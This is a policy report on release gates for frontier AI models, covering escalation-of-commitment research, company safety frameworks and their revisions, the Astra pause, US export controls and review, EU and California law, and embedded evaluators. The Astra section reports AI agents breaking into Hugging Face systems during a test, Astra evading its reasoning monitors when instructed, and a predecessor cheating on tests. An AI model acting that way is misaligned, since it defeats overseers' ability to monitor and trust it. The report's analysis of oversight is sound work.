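A more recent paper, Liang's *The goal is attainable* (2021), complicates the advice to set a fixed rule and bring in someone new. Liang gave the valve case to 128 MBA students. Half learned that the valve needed a market share of at least 25%, and then everyone learned that it had 23.75%. In a second experiment, with 129 students, the minimum was 10% and the result was 9.5%. The table shows the share of participants who continued.

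| | No stopping rule | Result just below the rule |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, launched the product | 67% | 77% |
| First experiment, new to the decision | 35% | 69% |
| Second experiment, launched the product | 60% | 65% |
| Second experiment, new to the decision | 25% | 56% |

Without a rule, the newcomers were about half as likely to continue as the people who had launched the valve. This fits the main review of the field, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), a meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues. According to Liang, it found that the need to justify one's earlier decisions strongly drove escalation. When there was a rule and the product had narrowly missed it, most of the difference between the two groups disappeared. The rule had no statistically significant effect on the people who had launched the product.

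Liang's explanation is that the rule becomes a goal in itself, and that people try harder when a goal is close. Participants given a rule did rate the product's performance as less bad and its objectives as more attainable. But the ratings also fit another explanation. Participants may have reasonably inferred from the 10% minimum that the company could accept a small market share, and so that 9.5% was not a disaster.

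In either case, participants had been told the minimum and most continued anyway, because nothing happened to anyone who disregarded it. The experiment is therefore evidence about rules that a decision-maker can overrule. A rule that automatically stopped the project at 9.5% would have given participants no decision to make.

Biyalogorsky and colleagues cite a 2002 study of commercial lending in which changing the decision-maker reduced escalation but did not eliminate it. Four experiments described in strategy+business found that newcomers who felt even a loose connection to their predecessor, such as a shared birthday, tended to continue the predecessor's course of action. Psychologists call this "vicarious entrapment". If such a trivial connection can matter, a reviewer who trained in the same laboratory as the developer's staff, or hopes to join them, may also be inclined to let a project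 continue.

### Gates inside real companies

Companies with formal gates also escalate their commitment to projects. Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, studied how the phone maker Sony Ericsson allocated resources to its projects. Early on, projects were so uncertain that hardly any evidence could refute a business case. Better evidence came later, but by then people were focused on finishing, which discouraged them from updating the case. When someone did revise a case downwards, the project seemed less likely to be stopped, apparently because the revision drew more of the organisation's attention to it. Data from a second company showed the same pattern.

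Many gates also produce no decision. *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance* (Cooper and Edgett, 2012) reports a survey of 211 businesses. In about half of them, gate meetings did not produce decisions and tended to serve as project updates. Only 37% said their gatekeepers generally made high-quality contributions. Missing gatekeepers and cancelled meetings were common in about half. Among the best performers, 85% had written go/kill criteria, compared with only a quarter of the worst.

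Companies reported these figures about themselves. The researchers sent the questionnaire to people already interested in product innovation, and ranked companies by how well they said their new products were doing. There were only about 27 best performers and 37 worst. A manager who is pleased with the results may well rate the gates favorably, so the survey can't show that written criteria caused the success. It also doesn't give the share of projects that were stopped at gates. A meeting that reaches no decision presumably lets the work continue, but it could also leave a team waiting for money.

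Cooper, who invented the stage-gate process, now wants gates to stop fewer projects. *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World* (Cooper and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2021 survey in which only 30% of the projects that companies approved for development succeeded in the market. Cooper and Zhao conclude that managers are poor at predicting winners and should spend less effort trying. They recommend that gatekeepers give each project a conditional go unless there is a good reason not to proceed, and that the product then be tested quickly with customers. They acknowledge the danger of a "perpetual-go machine", and suggest that companies monitor projects continuously and call a review when the figures turn bad.

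This advice is sensible for consumer products, since the company loses some money on a flop and learns something from it. It works badly when the first real test could cause a disaster. Under Cooper and Zhao's default, doubters would have to show that the next stage was dangerous, often before anyone had the evidence to do so.

### Lessons for designing a gate

The evidence favours thresholds written down by someone outside the team before the results arrive. The weight of each criterion should be set at the same time, since people tend to discount whichever measure has disappointed them. The SPICE panel had no such threshold for public engagement. AI developers mostly write their own thresholds, which resembles the kind of rule that helped executives least. The comparison is a little unfair, because it is harder for a company to quietly ignore a published policy than for an executive to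 ignore a private resolution. Still, Liang's near misses suggest that a published threshold also needs a fixed consequence, or at least a decision-maker who can't waive it alone.

The people who decide whether to stop a project should not be the ones who started it, and ideally they should not have spent months hearing the case for it. This is hard to arrange because a reviewer needs to know a good deal about a model to judge it. One option is to show reviewers the test results before the developer's interpretation, and to require a written account of how a decision to proceed could turn out to be wrong. Biyalogorsky and colleagues recommend the written account but warn that such analysis may not remove a bias that began as a hunch.

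There is less evidence about careers. *Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation* (Klingebiel and Rammer, 2021) found that firms that drop projects during development tend to reward people for abandoning them efficiently. These firms also tend to release resources in steps and have managers dedicated to the whole portfolio, so the effect of the rewards alone is unclear. A former chief executive of Kodak, quoted by Biyalogorsky and colleagues, counted a team that rightly stopped its own project as a success and called the project "the world's fastest failure". Few companies would find it easy to treat stopping a very expensive training run as a success. But they could at least guarantee the staff another project, much as some scientists kept their grants during the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research.

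Gatekeepers' past mistakes can also affect their later decisions. Nickel and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 302 innovation managers, comparing people who had earlier continued a bad project with people who had earlier dropped a good one. Those who had dropped a good project expected more regret about dropping another, which made the ones who focus on gains more likely to fund a failing project. Having continued a bad project made people less likely to fund a failing one, but only if they were less concerned with avoiding losses. A safety panel that halts a model and later learns it was harmless might similarly be more lenient the next time. Its members would have some protection if others judged them on what they could have known at the time.

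### Commercial failure and danger

All the valve experiments use versions of the same case, so a quirk of that case could affect several results at once. Participants also mostly decided alone, whereas members of a real panel argue with each other and have reputations to consider. The heavy use of students is probably less of a problem. Liang reports that Sleesman and colleagues found that escalation did not depend on whether participants were undergraduates, graduate students or working professionals.

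The thresholds also differ in direction, because a product must reach a minimum market share to continue, while a model must stay below a maximum level of danger. Liang's participants may have kept going because success seemed close. It is unclear whether people would be as forgiving of a model that slightly exceeded a limit on helping someone make a weapon.

The largest difference between these experiments and decisions about releasing AI models is who benefits from stopping. The valve company would have made more money by withdrawing its product, so persisting was a mistake by its own standards, and a better procedure would have served everyone. A dangerous AI model, however, might sell extremely well. Its developer could assess the evidence without bias, correctly conclude that release was profitable, and leave other people to bear the risk. New decision-makers and predetermined rules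 can reduce self-deception, but none of these experiments tested whether they restrain a company that would gain from going ahead.

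## How AI companies have used their own release gates

AI companies have reviewed their own models before release since at least 2021, usually when they stood to make a lot of money from releasing them. They have delayed or restricted models several times, and they have often rewritten their review rules. By some accounts, they have also bypassed a review. Most of what outsiders know comes from company announcements and journalists' sources, so the best-documented decisions are the ones somebody wanted made public.

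### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI, which were close business partners, set up a joint review process in 2021, before any law required one. According to Microsoft, a model that reached an agreed capability threshold went to the companies' Deployment Safety Board before its first release or its use in another product. They applied the process to several frontier models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

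Microsoft may have ignored the board before that release. According to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation, Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 in 2022 on users of its Bing search engine in India. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and the board had not cleared it. If this is right, the board had no way to block the test, because Microsoft ran the search engine and already had access to the model.

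OpenAI's directors were also poorly informed. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an account of the chief executive's brief removal in 2023, reports that Altman did not tell them about the test in India. In the winter of 2022, he told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that the joint board had approved only one of them.

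Another dispute was about whether a new model had to be referred to OpenAI's board. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave sworn testimony for the trial in Musk v. Altman. According to AI Directory, she said Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had decided the model did not need to go to the board. NIH staff who referred gain-of-function proposals had a written test, though a vague one, whereas Murati, by her account, had only Altman's report of what the lawyers thought.

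Much of this comes from people who had lost confidence in Altman's leadership, including Toner and Murati. The New Yorker drew partly on memos by Dario Amodei, who now runs a competitor. But the disputed facts are fairly easy to check, such as whether the lawyers had given that advice or how many enhancements the board had approved. A dated record of each referral and verdict that the directors could read would have settled most of these disputes.

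### Shorter tests and a missing report

OpenAI first tried out its new safety framework under time pressure when it launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Testers compressed the evaluations into one week to meet the launch date, according to a report carried by the Sun Journal. A company representative replied that the team responsible had the full support of top executives, and that he had foreseen the tight schedule and agreed on a fallback with them. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version the team had already tested.

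The fallback was a good idea because executives who can launch something else on the planned day have less reason to approve a model with bad results. But it did not address the lack of time to find those results.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers less than a week for safety checks on a major model, less time than for earlier releases. OpenAI denied compromising on safety. It said that its growing set of automated evaluations could keep up with faster releases and that it had not abandoned human-led tests. Automation could well do in a day what used to take a team a month, so outsiders would need to know which tests the company had dropped, not just how long testing took.

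The same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the safety report that normally accompanies its major models. Security researchers soon raised concerns about the model. OpenAI told CyberScoop that its framework covered deployments with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks no existing report addressed. It also pointed to a 2023 post in which it said it would prioritize safety testing of models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier".

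By that standard, GPT-4.1 probably did not need a report. But the company decides whether a model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, and if it decides the model does not, it publishes no report in which outsiders could check its reasoning. Oddly, the 2023 wording also means that a model could lose its priority for testing because a competitor had released a stronger one, even if the model itself had not changed.

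### Rules that changed close to a launch

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stricter protections called ASL-3, which included security against theft of the model's weights. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed that security standard. The old wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers the company had to guard against, while the new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic (2026), in its history of the policy, calls this a minor revision.

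The change may have been a sensible correction, since employees with legitimate access are very hard to stop. But the timing is awkward, because outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic could have met the old standard on 22 May. If it could not, it changed the criterion so that the model would pass.

An earlier revision followed a small breach. In its October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed its latest evaluations three days late. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying this would prevent rushed work. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company said none of these lapses posed more than a minimal risk. Few companies volunteer this much, and it would be wrong to penalise Anthropic for doing so. However, one of the two lessons it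 drew was that the policy needed more flexibility.

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, the same month as the release of GPT-4.1 and the report of shortened tests. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that the company stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would address these risks through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models. Those measures work after release, so the revised framework no longer covered these risks at the gate.

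Another dispute arose in August 2026 over the people who run the process. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had in July disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains.

Companies should revise their rules as they learn, and a policy written in 2023 could hardly have suited the models of 2026. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. One of them gave outsiders a larger role, so revisions don't always loosen the rules. But the people who want to release a model work for the same company that can amend the criteria, often in the same month.

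### Who decides at each company

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews the safeguards. It may recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections, and the company's leadership then decides, according to OpenAI's summary of its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. The framework itself says that outside experts inform this work, but it does not give them the decision.

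OpenAI's directors have more power than its advisers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) reported that the directors could hold back a model even if executives considered it safe. In September 2024 the board's Safety and Security Committee gained the authority to delay launches until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman left the committee and that Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee's authority is formally close to a veto by people who don't run the business, though directors also have a duty to the company.

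OpenAI's rules now leave more to judgement. Under the OpenAI (2023) framework, the company could release only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower with safeguards in place, and could keep developing only those rated "high" or lower. The test in the 2025 version is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so a model with the most dangerous level of ability, called Critical, can go ahead if OpenAI judges its safeguards good enough. The practical difference may be small, because the older ratings also took safeguards into account.

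The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, and to make sure it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on complying with new laws and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. In August, it announced a revision of that framework.

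Anthropic used to have the simplest gate of the four. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Under version 2.2, the last before the version 3.0 rewrite, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

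On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the promise to pause. One executive, quoted by Semafor, said it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The company gave up the binary trigger when it was becoming hard to tell whether a model had crossed such a threshold.

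The newer policy relies on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic estimates the risk from its deployed models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, has a section on external review of these reports and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, has had the power to request an external review and to approve or reject the company's choice of reviewers. These powers let the trust find out more about a model but not stop its release. Anthropic also clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this was hardly in doubt and doesn't replace an obligation to pause.

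*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework, from 2025. When a model reaches a "Critical Capability Level", the company's staff must write a safety case, an argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. The company can release the model generally only after a corporate governance body finds the case adequate. An earlier version of the framework, from February 2025, said that Google's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

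Google has also set an "early warning" level below its critical threshold for help with cyberattacks, and in 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed that level. It thought a later revision might reach the critical threshold within months, and said it had sped up work on safeguards. An early warning is useful because it gives staff time to prepare before a launch date is at stake. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) object that Google alone had decided where the threshold lay, whether the model had crossed it and what to do about it.

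At Meta, a leadership team approves a release, asks for more testing or requires further safeguards. Under the framework that Meta (2025) adopted in February of that year, the company stops developing a model rated "critical" risk, doesn't release one rated "high" and releases one rated "moderate". Outside experts take part in the assessments where Meta thinks it appropriate, but senior managers approve the final rating.

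Under Meta's definitions, a competitor's release can change the result even without a special clause. A model is critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and the framework covers only outcomes that people could not already bring about with existing tools. If a competitor has already released a model that can plan a certain attack, a Meta model with the same ability no longer enables anything unique. This reasoning is defensible for a single release, since withholding the second model might prevent very little, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

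### Delays and restrictions

Companies have nevertheless held models back. The table lists the main cases that they have disclosed.

| Date | Developer | What it held back | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Anthropic | Release of the first Claude, for roughly six months | Released |
| Summer 2025 | OpenAI | Release of a downloadable model, twice | Released in August 2025 |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | A handful of partners got access |
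| Summer 2026 | OpenAI | Parts of training, and the release of Astra | Released on 3 September, with some features restricted |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Planned for January 2027 |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | On hold until filters against misuse improve |

Amodei explained the first of these at the Council on Foreign Relations, saying the technology was so new that Anthropic wasn't sure how safe it was. OpenAI had a more specific reason in 2025. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*, it wanted more tests first because anyone could download that model's weights and the company could never recall them. A gate is most valuable for this sort of decision, because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards.

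Anthropic gave Mythos a Go for some users and a Hold for everyone else because it judged the model too good at finding software vulnerabilities for a public release. Two months earlier, the company had dropped its promise to pause. The case shows that a company can restrict a valuable model without such a promise, but the lack of one also left Anthropic free to release Mythos to everyone.

### How Astra passed

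OpenAI's account of its decisions on Astra is more detailed than any company's account of the other cases. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then stopped research runs in which a model could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and restored them one by one. Astra was not involved. But on the night of 6 August, staff concluded from tests of Astra that they could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported this the next day.

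That finding mattered because the framework requires safeguards against Critical abilities during development as well as before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in its latest models' reinforcement learning, a phase of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

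OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient for release (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features.

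The delay led OpenAI to isolate its research systems more strictly and to monitor Astra whenever it was used with tools. The company estimated that this monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has further filters for attempts that get past the model's own refusals.

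It is less clear that the written threshold caused the pause. Fortune (2026) called it the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, and noted that the framework had committed the company to do so at the Critical level. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its September post says that it paused training after the incident to strengthen its infrastructure. The break-in would have embarrassed the company into acting even without a framework. The threshold is probably a better explanation for why the restrictions on Astra continued after the two weeks.

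OpenAI also released Astra with a known weakness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI had found Astra better behaved overall, with no attempts to cheat in a test where Sol had cheated 56% of the time, and it treated the weakness as something to keep investigating. An outside panel might have agreed, or it might have asked for a conditional pass that required OpenAI to fix the problem by a set date.

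Anthropic, by contrast, said that August that its own models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies could have been right, since they had different models and different safeguards. But each applied its own rules to its own product, and OpenAI was already rewriting its rules. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

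### Anthropic's steps in November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced Anthropic's next three measures: the delay to pretraining, during which smaller-scale research continues; the pause on general releases of new frontier models; and, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before the company uses each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

The 14-day wait is the most unusual of these because it applies inside the company, where outsiders have the least influence. It gives testers two weeks with a model before the model starts helping to build its successor. But a gate also needs somebody to decide, when the wait ends, whether the results are good enough for that work to begin. If the work starts by default, the wait can easily become a formality. The pause on releases has a condition, better filters against misuse, but Anthropic decides when it has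 met that condition.

The delay to training may have little effect on when dangerous abilities arrive. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone them by a median of 2 to 3 days. Continued research could explain much of the gap, since staff can keep improving their methods during the delay and then train a better model in January. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but it would have to be too low by a factor of about 14 for the delay to postpone those abilities by the full six weeks.

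Lifland called the announcement a step in the right direction but not far enough. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, whereas Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. A short delay can still be worthwhile if staff use it to fix a particular security problem. The right measure of such a delay is whether they fixed the problem, which Anthropic could report in January.

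### How often a gate has said no

No company is known to have permanently abandoned a model in any of the disclosed cases. In Cooper's terms, each decision was a Hold or a Go with conditions, and the company's own leaders made most or all of the decisions. A developer that can add safeguards and try again will rarely need to abandon a model, so the absence of abandoned models doesn't show that the gates are weak.

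Outsiders also cannot calculate a refusal rate from these cases. They would need to know how many models and major updates came up for review, including those meant only for internal use, and how many were refused. Refusals are hard to count because a model that fails before it is announced may never get a public name. For example, the joint board approved one of three GPT-4 enhancements, so it had apparently refused or not yet cleared the other two. The public learned of this only because directors fell out with the chief executive.

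The public cases are a biased sample. A company gains a reputation for caution by announcing a delay, so it could present a delay as a safety measure when it needed one anyway, perhaps for lack of computing power. Public cases can also understate the effect of a gate, because engineers who expect a model to fail the review may fix it or drop it beforehand, as some scientists may have done with proposals bound for the P3CO panel.

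Internal auditors could collect roughly the numbers that outsiders lack. They check a company's controls and report to its board of directors, not to the managers whose work they check. The proposal for internal audit teams at AI companies would have them look for decisions that a framework had halted or materially altered. Auditors could also sample releases that nobody had sent for review and ask why, which would have caught the disagreement over the model in Murati's testimony.

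Anthropic's 2024 review shows that a company's staff can find lapses as small as a three-day delay. Anthropic has since given employees more ways to report suspected breaches of the policy, including informal inquiries. But an auditor's findings go to the directors first, and the company chooses what to publish. It could publish yearly totals of models reviewed, passed, passed with conditions, postponed and refused without naming a product or revealing a trade secret. The US health department published at least that much about its gain-of-function reviews.

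## Outside reviewers of AI models: governments and embedded assessors

Until 2026, AI companies mostly judged their own models. That year, the US government began reviewing some models before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work in their offices. None of these reviewers has formal authority to refuse a release, but the US government has kept models from the public using a power separate from the review.

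### The review set up in June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic unveiled Mythos. The order concerns "covered frontier models", which are defined by their hacking ability. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, federal agencies must maintain a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model is covered. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would apparently not be covered.

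Taking part is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom they choose together. Tom's Hardware reported that Trump had abandoned a draft with a 90-day window in May. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the public may wait longer than 30 days, because general release typically follows a period in which only the partners have the model.

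The classified benchmark complicates referral. For gain-of-function proposals, staff at the funding agency decided what went to the panel. Here the developer decides, but it doesn't know the threshold, so it has to ask the reviewers whether its model needs a review. A cautious company will do so, but one that would rather not know can say it had no way to tell from public information that its model was covered.

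Summaries of the order name different agencies. Roll Call (2026) lists the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists the Treasury, the Defense Department and the NSA, while Tom's Hardware leaves out the Treasury and adds the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). All of these lists are probably incomplete, and readers can't tell from them which agency tests a particular model.

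The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that Chris Fall would be CAISI's new director. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the government had not hired the experts it needed and had ended up with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

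The order does not authorise anyone to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). One clause rules out using it to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argued that the president had no lawful alternative, because he would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to require permits, and the courts would have stopped him without one.

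### Three models in June

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the public lost access to the models, while PYMNTS says the controls blocked Anthropic from releasing a new product. Either way, the government restricted a commercial model without using the voluntary review. Export controls limit what a company may supply to foreigners. They presumably affected everyone because a company that sells a model online may struggle to serve only Americans.

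The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, pointed to research that raises significant doubts about whether export rules cover AI models at all. It also expected developers to start worrying about the next time an old law is used in a new way. Anthropic has since released a newer version of Fable to the public, so the controls did not keep the product off the market permanently.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Altman called this "bad news". According to the risk consultancy RANE (2026), OpenAI said that this way of deciding who gets a model should not become the long-term norm. On 8 July, 12 days after the partners got the model, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

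The White House told CNBC that it does not approve releases, which could still be accurate if officials had only withdrawn their request. Whether officials approved the release or withdrew a request mattered little to OpenAI, which was working with the government to reach general availability and needed to know when it could go ahead.

### The case for calling it licensing

Adam Conner makes the fullest argument that this amounts to licensing. He wrote both the October Lawfare article and the earlier one for the Center for American Progress, the left-leaning think tank where he works. He accepts that no single step created a licence, but notes that the government restricted one company's models and two weeks later a rival accepted an unwanted limit. He argues that once officials have shown what they can do to a company that displeases them, their next request carries a threat, even under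 an order that forbids mandatory licensing.

This is a persuasive reading of June, but it rests on very few events. No developer is known to have turned down a request, so it isn't clear whether a refusal would lead to export controls, a quiet compromise or nothing. The Defense Department had also been fighting Anthropic since February, after a dispute over a contract for classified systems, and the administration was defending in court its attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". The export controls could have been retaliation, a genuine response to Mythos's hacking ability, or both. Conner concedes that the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

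The motive matters because it will affect what companies learn. If Commerce acted on the hacking risk, a developer can avoid trouble by building better safeguards. If it acted out of hostility, the developer would do better to stay on good terms with the White House, which would not improve safety.

Opponents of regulation have complained too. RANE warned that the limits could slow American developers and help Chinese rivals win sales abroad. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Some of this damage comes from unpredictability, since a company can plan around a fixed 30-day wait much more easily than around a request that arrives just before a launch.

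### Rules that few people have read

The administration finished the framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. A week or so earlier, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) had listed the main unknowns: how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model, and whether taking part was really voluntary. Publishing the framework would have answered at least the first two. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later reported that the public still had not seen it. In mid-October Conner was still asking which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests models before release.

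The large developers that take part presumably know the rules that apply to them, but a start-up can't look them up, and neither can a customer who wonders why a product is late. Conner also worries about favouritism. Officials choosing trusted partners could give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and leave out the other's, or they could hold back a competitor of a company in which the president's family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, and he offers no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to notice if one did because the rules are secret.

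The White House says publicly that it is working with industry, not regulating it. When Trump signed the order, his spokeswoman Liz Huston told the New York Times that it was a "common-sense approach" that balanced innovation and security, according to IAPP. That position may reassure companies that fear regulation, but the White House hasn't explained why nobody else can read the rules.

Some of the secrecy has a better defence. Adversaries could learn from a public hacking benchmark which abilities worry the NSA, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold. Neither reason justifies withholding the timetable, the name of the official who decides or the procedure for objecting. P3CO published its criteria even though it kept its reviewers' names secret.

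*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the review exempts open-weight models made by US companies. This exemption is hard to reconcile with safety, because developers can't recall these models once people have downloaded them, which makes them the hardest releases to correct.

As of early December, no published rule from the Commerce Department or anyone else appears to make the review compulsory, although outsiders would struggle to detect an informal requirement. The arrangement is still changing. In *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in October that a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers. He also described a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, to make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new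 models. The June order has no such requirement, because its review begins when a developer is preparing to share a model with partners.

### Europe and California

The European Commission has clearer legal powers than the US reviewers, but it mostly uses them after a model reaches the market. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The law presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk. Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, but does not need permission to train or sell it.

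Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents. If they aren't enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice comes closer to a gate. Companies that sign it agree to give the Commission's AI Office a safety report by the time a model goes on the market and, with some exceptions, to have independent evaluators test the model. They can release it without waiting for a reply. The notification about computing power could alert officials during training, but their authority to restrict a model not yet on the European market is much less certain, partly because the act exempts research.

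California's Senate Bill 53 relies on disclosure. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must write a safety policy and, by the time it releases a new frontier model, publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks and the role that outside evaluators played. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use of its models. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

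No California official has to approve the release. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, a small sum for a company of that size. The law's main value is probably the record it creates. If a model like GPT-4.1 met the law's definition, OpenAI would find it harder today to release it without a safety report.

### METR's six staff at Anthropic

Embedded assessors work inside an AI company but for another organisation. In September 2026, Amodei proposed them for the whole industry and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

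Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company's first team of assessors came from METR. The six assessors have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) adds that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive information but can't veto their reports. The company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

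The earlier terms were much stricter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's own report and that the company could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, which speaks well of it, but a reviewer who knows the company has a veto may write more cautiously even if it is never used.

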